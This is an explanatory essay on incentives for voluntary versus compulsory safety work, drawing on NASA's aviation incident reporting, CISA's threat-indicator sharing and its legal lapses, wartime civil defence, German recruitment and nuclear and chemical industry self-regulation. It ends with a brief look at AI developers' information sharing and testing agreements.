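*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, models how sharing information affects what firms spend on security. In the model, firms that share spend less because each can use what the others have learned. Security may still improve, but without some further incentive, each firm tries to free-ride by holding back its own information.

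Firms that cut their security spending because they share incident reports are left less protected if the sharing stops. For example, two firms might each spend 10 million on security if they worked alone. If sharing gives each firm half the benefit of the other's spending, each can get the same protection for about 6.7 million. But a firm's reports protect only the other firm, so neither has a selfish reason to keep filing them. If both stop, each has only about 6.7 million worth of protection until it raises its budget again.

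Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing and security spending rise together, and sharing is worth more in highly competitive industries. The models make different assumptions about how security affects a firm's sales, so an organiser can't tell from theory alone which applies. It would be sensible to ask members each year whether they have cut their own security budgets since joining.

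### What happens to a report at NASA

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a scheme for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to penalise pilots.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from individuals, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The reporter describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, ASRS alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem, but it cannot order them to act.

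An analyst may call the reporter to ask for more detail. ASRS then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. The analysts remove the names of people and companies, and delete or generalise dates, times and anything else that might identify the reporter. After this, NASA can no longer tell the FAA who wrote the report.

ASRS publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and retells some of them in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. It also searches the database on behalf of investigators and researchers. A pilot can therefore learn from another airline's near miss without knowing which airline it was. Pilots at other airlines could not learn this way from United's internal warning in 1974.

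### What the reporter gains, and where protection ends

FAA rules forbid the agency to use an ASRS report to penalise the person who filed it. The report can also help if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, for example from radar. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
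- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA's promise also does not bind employers or stop anyone from suing.

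The waiver is a selective incentive, because only those who report can use it. Its value does not depend on how likely the reporter thinks a disaster is, so it is particularly useful when the risk seems remote. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a reason to file within ten days, even if the pilot is certain there was no danger of a collision. The waiver would do less for an airline that mainly fears lawsuits, although removing company names gives the airline some protection from bad publicity.

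### What the number of reports can show

ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, with roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. People evidently trust the scheme enough to keep using it. But, as with the flaws found in OpenSSL, a rising total may mean only that people are reporting more.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a publicity campaign | 2,000 | 50 per cent | 1,000 |
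| After it | 1,200 | 90 per cent | 1,080 |

In this example, reports rise by 8 per cent while incidents fall by 40 per cent. Someone who judged safety by the number of reports would think it had got worse. Many ASRS reports now come through airlines' own reporting programmes, so a new agreement with one large airline could raise the total even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

The number of reports does give a minimum for the number of incidents. If ASRS receives reports of 300 separate wrong turns at an airport, at least 300 happened, apart from any false reports. One well-described incident may be enough to justify repainting a sign.

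Incident records help prevent accidents only if people act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners came close to each other near the airport. An organiser should therefore track how many reports led to a repair or a changed procedure, and how long that took.

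### Why Automated Indicator Sharing shrank

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that pays for the CVE catalogue, also runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). This free scheme, which began in 2016, lets companies and government agencies exchange "indicators" of cyberattacks, such as the internet address of a computer that attackers are using. Unlike ASRS, where people read every report, AIS passes most indicators from one machine to another in real time.

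The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, regularly reviews the scheme. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
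| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

From 2020 to 2022 the number of participants fell by more than half and the volume shared fell by 93 per cent. Most of the participants who left did so in 2021, when volume dropped by only 18 per cent. Volume collapsed the following year, though few participants left then.

One federal agency, which the inspector general did not name, caused most of the collapse in volume. It had supplied about 9 million indicators and stopped sharing in 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* explains that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS.

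The loss of participants is harder to explain, but the inspector general mainly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep them. CISA stopped all promotion of AIS in May 2022 without giving a reason, and one major organisation found out about the scheme only through its own research. The pause began too late to explain the departures in 2021, though it may have made those participants harder to replace. CISA also switched off the old version of AIS in May 2023, so some of that year's losses may have been participants who never moved to the new one.

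Poor data probably gave participants a reason to leave. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) describes interviews with eight participating organisations. The organisations generally said that the information was not consistently useful, because most indicators lacked enough context to act on. Some indicators were false alarms that pointed to harmless sites, and a company that blocks a harmless address may cut off its own customers. The inspector general had found the same problems in the previous review, before participation peaked, so these weaknesses do not explain why so many participants left in 2021 in particular.

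CISA had too few people to fix this. It lost two contractor posts on the project in August 2021, and it had already dropped the dashboard that counted indicators because of staff shortages. The inspector general could not verify the number CISA gave for 2020, so the 93 per cent fall is approximate. In March 2022 CISA added a score that shows whether other sources support an indicator, so participants can filter out doubtful ones.

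CISA officials described agencies that lacked the staff to prepare data, wanted to share only within their own sector, or thought they had nothing unique to offer. None of these recorded causes is a belief that cyberattacks are unlikely. But the inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback for the 2025 review, and only 10 gave any, all of them private organisations. These ten found AIS useful, as one would expect of participants who had stayed and chosen to reply. Others may have become less concerned about cyberattacks without telling anyone.

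An organisation that leaves AIS may also still be sharing through other channels. Many receive the same indicators through an industry group or a commercial product. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, 2025) lists many other channels, from email to a Pentagon portal for defence contractors, and finds that sharing improved overall in 2023 and 2024.

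### One contributor's share of the total

AIS volume recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the federal one, about 4.4 million in each. The inspector general's total of 10.3 million adds the collections together, so if the platform posted the same indicators to both, that total includes them twice.

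Without the platform, the total for 2024 would have been about 1.5 million, still roughly 40 per cent more than in 2023. That increase is a much better guide to how the rest of the scheme was doing. An organiser should publish the total with and without the largest contributor every year. If CISA had done this in 2021, its reliance on one federal agency would have been obvious before the agency left.

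A high concentration of contributions doesn't always mean that organisations are apathetic. The platform passes on indicators from its own customers, so many organisations may have supplied the data. Turning away a large contributor just to make the shares more equal would also make little sense. But if the platform disconnected, the scheme would lose all of those customers' indicators. The organiser can ask the platform to give several months' notice before leaving, and arrange for its most important customers to connect directly if necessary.

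The number of indicators participants used is also worth checking. A million outdated addresses can be less useful than one report that explains how an attacker got in. At about $1 million a month, AIS cost roughly $11 per indicator in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024, but this drop came from one platform joining and did not make the scheme ten times better value.

### The 2015 Act and its lapses

Companies that share threat information through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (Lawyers often call the Act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA.) The Act protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust liability when they share according to its rules, and exempts what they give the government from public-records requests. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

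*CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a company sharing information with the government gets liability protection only if it uses the DHS process, such as AIS. The protection does not expressly cover a company that gives the same information to the FBI. An organiser should tell members which channel to use, because an engineer dealing with an attack may otherwise call whichever official they know.

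Without the Act, lawyers rather than security staff decide whether to share. The attackers will have moved to another address by the end of the necessary legal reviews, which Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government can take months or years (*Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*).

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, and has since renewed it only for short periods.

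| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired as a government shutdown began |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again for several days |
| 3 February 2026 | The president signed an extension to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 |

The February extension also covered the earlier lapses, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that had kept sharing during those lapses were therefore protected retroactively, though they could not have counted on this at the time.

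Both parties support a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked one because he wants it to restrict government pressure on social media companies (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). At the end of November, another short-term funding bill looked inevitable (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). Such a bill would prevent a third lapse only if it also extended the Act.

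### Whether sharing fell during the lapses

Some experts expected the first lapse to be disastrous. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025) quotes a former Pentagon adviser who predicted that information sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight".

About a month after the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lapsed, Nick Andersen of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady" (The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). He credited long-standing relationships and the practical need to cooperate. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judged that the lapse had a limited effect on actual sharing.

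Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. A year after the first lapse, he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share and existing ones from sharing more. This is plausible, because a company with agreements and trusted contacts can carry on from habit, whereas a newcomer has to persuade its lawyers first. The damage might not appear until years later, when old members leave and nobody replaces them.

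These are the impressions of people who run sharing schemes, and Andersen had an interest in reporting good news. Weekly counts of indicators from the same participants before, during and after each lapse would be much stronger evidence, as would the number of organisations that joined. Both lapses were also short, and companies might behave differently if they expected to have no protection for years.

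Daniel also noticed that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts to staff and funding. In November 2026 the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, though it had begun hiring again, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). Members who keep sending information but get less back have good reason to stop, regardless of the law.

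### How compulsory reports would fit in

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will make some reports compulsory. Organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). By comparison, CISA's voluntary Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) scheme had 105 participants in 2024.

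The duty has not yet taken effect. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025, as well as two later targets. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final text is not public. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

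Compulsory reports would not replace voluntary ones, because they cover different events. A hospital would have to report an attack that locked its systems, but usually not one that it noticed and blocked. A report of the blocked attack might be more useful, since it could show others how to stop the attackers. A 72-hour deadline is also too slow to warn the next target, whereas AIS can send a warning in seconds. Many small businesses will be exempt but can still report voluntarily.

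Mandatory and voluntary reports could also be more useful together. If 200 companies had to report break-ins by one group of attackers and only 20 of them had shared anything about the group voluntarily, CISA would have a rough measure of how much the voluntary scheme was missing. In November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports, with standard terms for attackers' methods, so that staff can more easily recognise related incidents.

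Companies may treat the legal minimum as all they need to report, much as parents in Haifa seem to have treated the fine as a price. The same few people may also have to write both the mandatory and the voluntary reports. Businesses have complained that the proposed rule overlaps with other reporting duties. CIRCIA allows an exception for companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has a sharing agreement, and wider use of this exception would leave security staff more time for voluntary reports.

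## Deciding when to compel

CIRCIA, the American law that makes incident reports compulsory, will bring in information that many organisations would never have volunteered. An organiser who has tried persuasion and rewards may want a similar law. It would reach people whom no campaign can persuade, but somebody has to enforce it, and people who contribute because they must may do no more than it requires.

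### Four kinds of duty

A law can require people to join, pay, report or meet a standard. Which requirement makes sense depends mainly on how contributions combine.

| Duty | Work it suits | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| To join | Work that needs people on the spot, such as watching for fires | Effort once they arrive |
| To pay | Threshold and best-shot goods, such as a siren network or a testing laboratory | Good use of the money |
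| To report | Dangers that become apparent only when many reports are combined | Frank and detailed reports |
| To meet a standard | Weakest-link goods, such as a sea wall | Anything above the standard |

If one careful laboratory can test a component for everyone, a law requiring ten organisations to each run the test would waste most of their work. Charging each of them a tenth of the laboratory's bill would avoid that waste. But a tax on landowners improves a sea wall only if someone uses the money to repair the low section.

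### The case for compulsion

The first argument for compulsion is that voluntary schemes tend to miss the people who take the danger least seriously, and with a weakest-link good their contributions matter most. An industry's reputation can work in the same way. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes a US report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as concluding that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its lowest-performing members. The counterargument is that a law may achieve coverage only on paper, as when a landowner builds a wall to the legal height but neglects its foundations.

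Compulsion also seems fairer to those who already contribute. In the earlier example of ten organisations that face a 20 per cent risk of disaster, one that refuses to pay still gains about 3.3 million from the work of the other nine. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit when others follow shared rules owe them the same in return. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that giving people something they did not ask for does not oblige them to give anything back.

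One way to judge between them is to ask whether the person would have accepted the bargain. At that level of risk, each of the ten organisations is better off if all of them pay, so a refusal looks like an attempt to get the same benefit without paying. But an organisation with only 10 million at stake, instead of 100 million, would be paying 1 million to save less than 0.4 million, and could fairly object to an equal charge. Charging each member in proportion to its possible loss would meet that objection.

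Finally, compulsion can protect a scheme from collapse. Conditional cooperators keep contributing if they are sure that others will too. *Policing pollution*, a study of the chemical industry for Australia's Criminology Research Council, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the minority who free-ride to follow the code.

However, people sometimes leave work that is no longer useful, as some of the American ground observers did. If a law had kept them there, the Air Force would have had even less reason to ask what the posts were for. A law that stops people from leaving should therefore expire unless a new review of the danger justifies renewing it.

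### The case for keeping it voluntary

Volunteers often do more than anyone could order them to do, and compulsion may crowd out that willingness. This matters a great deal for a rescue team but much less for a simple task such as paying for equipment, because the money buys just as much when it is given reluctantly.

A more serious concern is that compelled reports may be less candid. A company that must report an incident can have its lawyers write a few sentences that are accurate but useless. Legal protection can help, and the kind that makes pilots willing to describe their mistakes to NASA could also cover reports that the law requires.

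The argument from liberty is strongest when the duty takes up a person's time or puts them in danger, and weakest when it costs a company money. It must also be weighed against the interests of those who bear the risk. People who live beside a chemical plant have not agreed to let its owner skip inspections, so the owner's freedom of choice alone does not justify skipping them.

Voluntary schemes also need less policing. Suppose that six of the ten organisations already contribute, and that enforcing a duty would cost 0.3 million for each of the ten. The law would bring in four more contributions, at a cost of 4 million for the work and 3 million for enforcement, or 1.75 million per contribution. It would be worthwhile only if the remaining risk were above about 9 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the work alone. Between those figures, the group is better off tolerating the four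 free riders. But recruiting volunteers also costs money, so the cost of enforcement should be compared with what the organiser would otherwise spend on campaigns and rewards.

### The Territorial Force and the campaign for compulsory training

Britain debated compulsory military service before the First World War. In 1908 the government created the Territorial Force, a part-time army, to strengthen the country's defences without conscription. Joining was voluntary, but men who enlisted had a legal duty to train. They did not have to serve overseas unless they volunteered.

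The force's planned strength was just over 310,000. Its membership peaked at about 270,000 in 1909 and had fallen to about 246,000 by 1913, less than 80 per cent of the plan. The National Service League, a pressure group founded in 1902, wanted compulsory training for men aged 18 to 30. To make the idea more acceptable, it proposed a part-time force for home defence only, with two months' training in camp followed by three annual camps.

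The League's plan would probably have filled the ranks, but the shortage did not prove that the plan was needed. No invasion came, so nobody found out whether 246,000 part-time soldiers were enough to resist one. As with the Civil Defence Corps, an organiser has to show that the danger justifies the target before treating a shortfall as a failure.

The war also showed how quickly willingness can change. In peacetime, fewer than one in ten Territorials had agreed to serve abroad. By 26 September 1914, less than two months after Britain entered the war, 72 per cent had. Roughly 2.5 million men volunteered for the army as a whole before conscription began in 1916. Volunteers had met the sudden demand but could not replace heavy losses year after year, and the 1916 law obliged Territorials under 41 to accept overseas service or resign.

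### Compulsory fire-watching and the Home Guard

On 29 December 1940, German aircraft dropped thousands of small fire bombs on the City of London. It was a Sunday, and many offices and warehouses were locked and empty. Someone with sand or a hand pump could often put out one of these bombs, but a fire in an empty building could spread to the whole street. In January 1941 the government made fire-watching compulsory at business premises.

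Rooftop watching is one of the better cases for a duty to join. The danger was obvious, one unwatched building threatened its neighbours, and the task was simple enough for a reluctant person to do. But many men applied for exemption when they had to register. When a duty is unpopular and has many exceptions, officials have to judge the excuses, and each person they excuse leaves the roof a watcher short, even if the excuse is good.

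The Home Guard began as a volunteer force in May 1940, when a German invasion seemed close. More than 1.5 million men served in it. About one in five men outside the forces, the police and civil defence was a member. At first, members could resign at short notice. From early 1942, with invasion less likely, the government could order men to join units that were short of members, and members could no longer resign. They had to serve for up to 48 hours a month, and a court could fine or imprison those who stayed away.

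The Home Guard reached about 1.8 million members in 1943. That total does not show how useful compulsion was, because it includes men who would have stayed anyway and men who came only to avoid prosecution. As with the Ground Observer Corps, attendance would be a better measure than enrolment. The government relied on volunteers while people were afraid, and turned to compulsion when the danger seemed more remote but the military still wanted the men.

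### Germany's volunteers, with conscription in reserve

Germany suspended conscription in 2011 and is now trying to enlarge its armed forces without bringing it back. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, men must fill in a questionnaire when they turn 18 about their fitness and willingness to serve, which is optional for women. Men born from 2008 on must also have a medical examination. Service remains voluntary, but conscription could return if too few people volunteer, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Neuer Wehrdienst* (2026). TVN24's *Bundeswehra liczy ponad 184 tysiące żołnierzy, najwięcej od 12 lat* (2026) adds that the government could choose conscripts by lottery.

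Germany's military service scheme is an example of compulsion in reserve, meaning a voluntary scheme backed by a credible prospect of legal duties if too few take part. Men must return a form but serve only if they choose to, and the two parts have had very different results. Deutschlandfunk reported in June that 96 per cent of men had returned the form on time. More than one in five of the men who replied were interested in serving, but the armed forces had selected only about 530 people to start in 2026, out of 298,000 who had received the form, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cererile de înrolare în armata germană au crescut brusc* (2026). Selection takes time, so the number selected should rise. Soha's *Người khổng lồ thức giấc* (2026) gives the defence ministry's figures for the end of July.

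| | End of July 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Serving soldiers | 186,700 | Up 2 per cent |
| Applications so far in the year | 47,300 | Up 26 per cent |
| New recruits so far in the year | 15,400 | Up 12 per cent |
| Volunteers and short-term soldiers in the new system | 12,100 | Up 6 per cent |

Germany's armed forces are at their largest in 13 years, but they are growing too slowly to reach their goal of 260,000 soldiers by 2035. They gained 3,700 in a year and would need to gain about 8,000 a year. According to haqqin.az's *Бундесвер бьет рекорды* (2026), the ministry had expected to have 20,000 "voluntary conscripts" (short-service volunteers) in 2026, after missing a target of 15,000 in 2025.

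Recruiting more people will not be enough if they leave. TVN24 reports that a quarter of recruits drop out, and that 3,867 people applied for recognition as conscientious objectors in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before. Some may have applied in case a draft was introduced.

It is hard to tell how much the prospect of conscription has helped, because the new system also offers better incentives and Russia's war in Ukraine has made the danger seem closer. The threat may not do much by itself. One recruit will not decide whether conscription returns, so an 18-year-old who dreads it has little reason to volunteer to prevent it and can free-ride on others' willingness to serve. The threat would work much better on ten companies if each knew that its own refusal could lead to compulsion.

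### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear power companies were in a similar position after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They feared that another accident at any plant would threaten them all, and within the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

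The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked at INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how its inspections worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people, some permanent inspectors and others on loan from other companies, visited each of the 66 sites every two years. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and reviewing their findings, then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

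Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the 26 companies' chief executives in private. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. The grades stayed secret from the public, which made it easier for plants to be open with the inspectors but meant outsiders had to trust the process.

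INPO also had several ways to put pressure on a company that did not respond. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes talking to the chief executive, then approaching the company's board, and finally suspending the company. INPO had never suspended a member, but suspension would have made it harder for a company to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer could also read INPO's evaluations. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order a plant to close. INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

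The industry improved greatly. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, a typical plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

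We cannot credit INPO with all of the improvement in safety. Every operator joined, so there were no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison, and the NRC regulated them throughout. Operators also had a strong financial reason to improve. INPO's head of industry strategy puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Membership did not guarantee safety, either. In 2002 INPO had to warn its members about a badly damaged reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant, and it blamed the damage partly on a poor safety culture.

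### Responsible Care with and without checks

The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Companies had to adopt the programme's more than 100 management practices to stay in the association. But the programme set no pollution targets that members had to meet, and companies assessed their own progress. At first, only a consultant knew how each member was doing, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*.

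King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same part of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The second result was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but they found no sign that it had helped. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement while falling behind its competitors.

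King and Lenox thought membership might have served as a smokescreen, letting a company with a poor record share in the programme's good name while outsiders could not easily see how little it had done. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* Using data up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

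Membership may have reduced accidents, however. Estimates for the same period range from 0.7 to 3 accidents prevented a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A chemical company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. That could explain why members took the safety code more seriously than the pollution code, though nobody has tested this directly.

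| | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | About 180 |
| Who checked | Visiting inspectors | The companies themselves |
| Who saw a poor result | All the chief executives | A consultant |
| What could follow | Pressure from peers, insurers and the regulator | Mostly encouragement |

The chemical association gradually became stricter. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began reporting laggards by name to a committee of its board. Nash writes that some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and show all members the ranking. From 2005, members needed certification from an outside auditor.

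In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that these changes seemed to have helped, and that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Studies of certification are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

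One possible reason is that auditors were checking the wrong thing. In an earlier, optional version of the audits, a team confirmed that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but did not judge whether the plan worked. Nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). An organiser who wants an inspection to improve safety should have the inspector test the plan with a drill as well as read it.

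### Groups that choose their own rules

Both industries wrote their own rules, and experiments suggest this can matter. In the 2009 experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, each player first decided whether to join an organisation that would force its members to contribute. Those who joined then voted on whether to bring it into force, which required all of them to agree. Players who stayed out could keep their money and still share the benefits.

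Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. The payoffs, before the cost of enforcement, are as follows.

| Players bound to contribute | Each bound player ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Four | 32 | – |

Three players gain by binding themselves even if the fourth refuses. But in the experiment, players often voted against an organisation that left someone out, and most of the organisations that came into force included everybody. People were apparently willing to give up some money to avoid being exploited. An organiser who asks willing members to accept binding duties should therefore expect them to ask what will happen to those who refuse.

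Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) tested whether a rule works better when people have voted for it. This is hard to test because groups that vote for a penalty may already be more cooperative. In their experiment, players voted on whether to fine anyone who took advantage of a cooperative partner. A computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and ended up with the same rule, some through the vote and others through the computer's choice.

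The fine increased cooperation more when the players voted it in than when the computer imposed it. Even with the fine, cooperating paid only if the partner cooperated too, so the vote may have reassured players about each other. This result is a good reason to let members vote on a duty before asking a government to impose it. But the players were students playing for small sums, and a company that loses a vote on an expensive duty may feel less cooperative than the students did.

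### When voluntary work has failed

To justify compulsion, the organiser first has to show that the danger is still great enough to make the work worthwhile, and that there are too few active members to do it. A fall in membership is not enough on its own. The reasons people are leaving also matter. If they think the work is useless, or nobody has paid their expenses, a law would force them to put up with a problem that the organiser ought to fix.

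The case for a law is much stronger when members agree that the work is useful but each is waiting for the others, and when pledges and assurance contracts have already failed. It is stronger still when the scheme cannot work without the people who refuse, such as the owner of the lowest section of a sea wall.

Some voluntary schemes fail without losing any members, because they exist mainly to keep regulators away. The oil spill commission gives the example of coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. After political opposition blocked regulation, American power companies relied on a voluntary plan, and the federal environmental agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Organisers and governments should be suspicious of any scheme where no member has ever failed an inspection, outsiders can't see the results, and nobody can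 name anything members have stopped doing.

### A compulsory minimum with voluntary work above it

A government can compel the part of the work that everyone has to do and leave the rest to volunteers. For example, landowners might have a legal duty to keep a flood wall at two metres, while volunteers patrol it and report cracks.

A federal rule requires American nuclear plants to train their staff properly, and most meet it through accreditation run by INPO. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, explains that a panel of five, at least three of them from outside the power companies, decides every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation. The NRC checks each year that the process still does what the rule intends. INPO's other standards go beyond the law, and companies follow them as members.

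As with incident reports, the required minimum can become all that anyone does. Setting it higher does not necessarily help, because members then have less time and money for voluntary work. The organiser should check whether voluntary contributions fall after the requirement begins, and keep some rewards for members who exceed the minimum.

A regulator may also rely too much on the volunteers. The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. Yet Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor developers, so others may join later. But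 if the NRC cuts its inspections before they join, the new plants could have less oversight from both the NRC and INPO.

A threat to compel can fail because nobody believes it. A government that says it will act "if too few take part" can always decide that the numbers are nearly good enough, particularly in a quiet year. Naming the number and the date in advance would be better. For example, the government could commit to requiring every plant to accept outside inspections if fewer than 95 per cent have done so by the end of 2028. The duty could also apply only to plants that had not volunteered, which would give each owner a reason to volunteer whatever it expected the others to do.

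## Voluntary testing and sharing among AI developers

AI developers do much of their shared safety work under a very vague threat of being forced to do it. The US government has said it might one day turn their promises into law, but it hasn't said when or what would make it do so.

Developers contribute in three main ways. They tell each other about weaknesses and attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They let a government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models before release. In September 2026, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI), which commits them to internal controls and outside audits.

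| Company | Shares through the Forum | Testing agreement with CAISI by May 2026 | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

Only three companies take part in all of them. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, officials or journalists' unnamed sources, so outsiders have much better evidence of what developers have promised than of what they have done.

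### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons.

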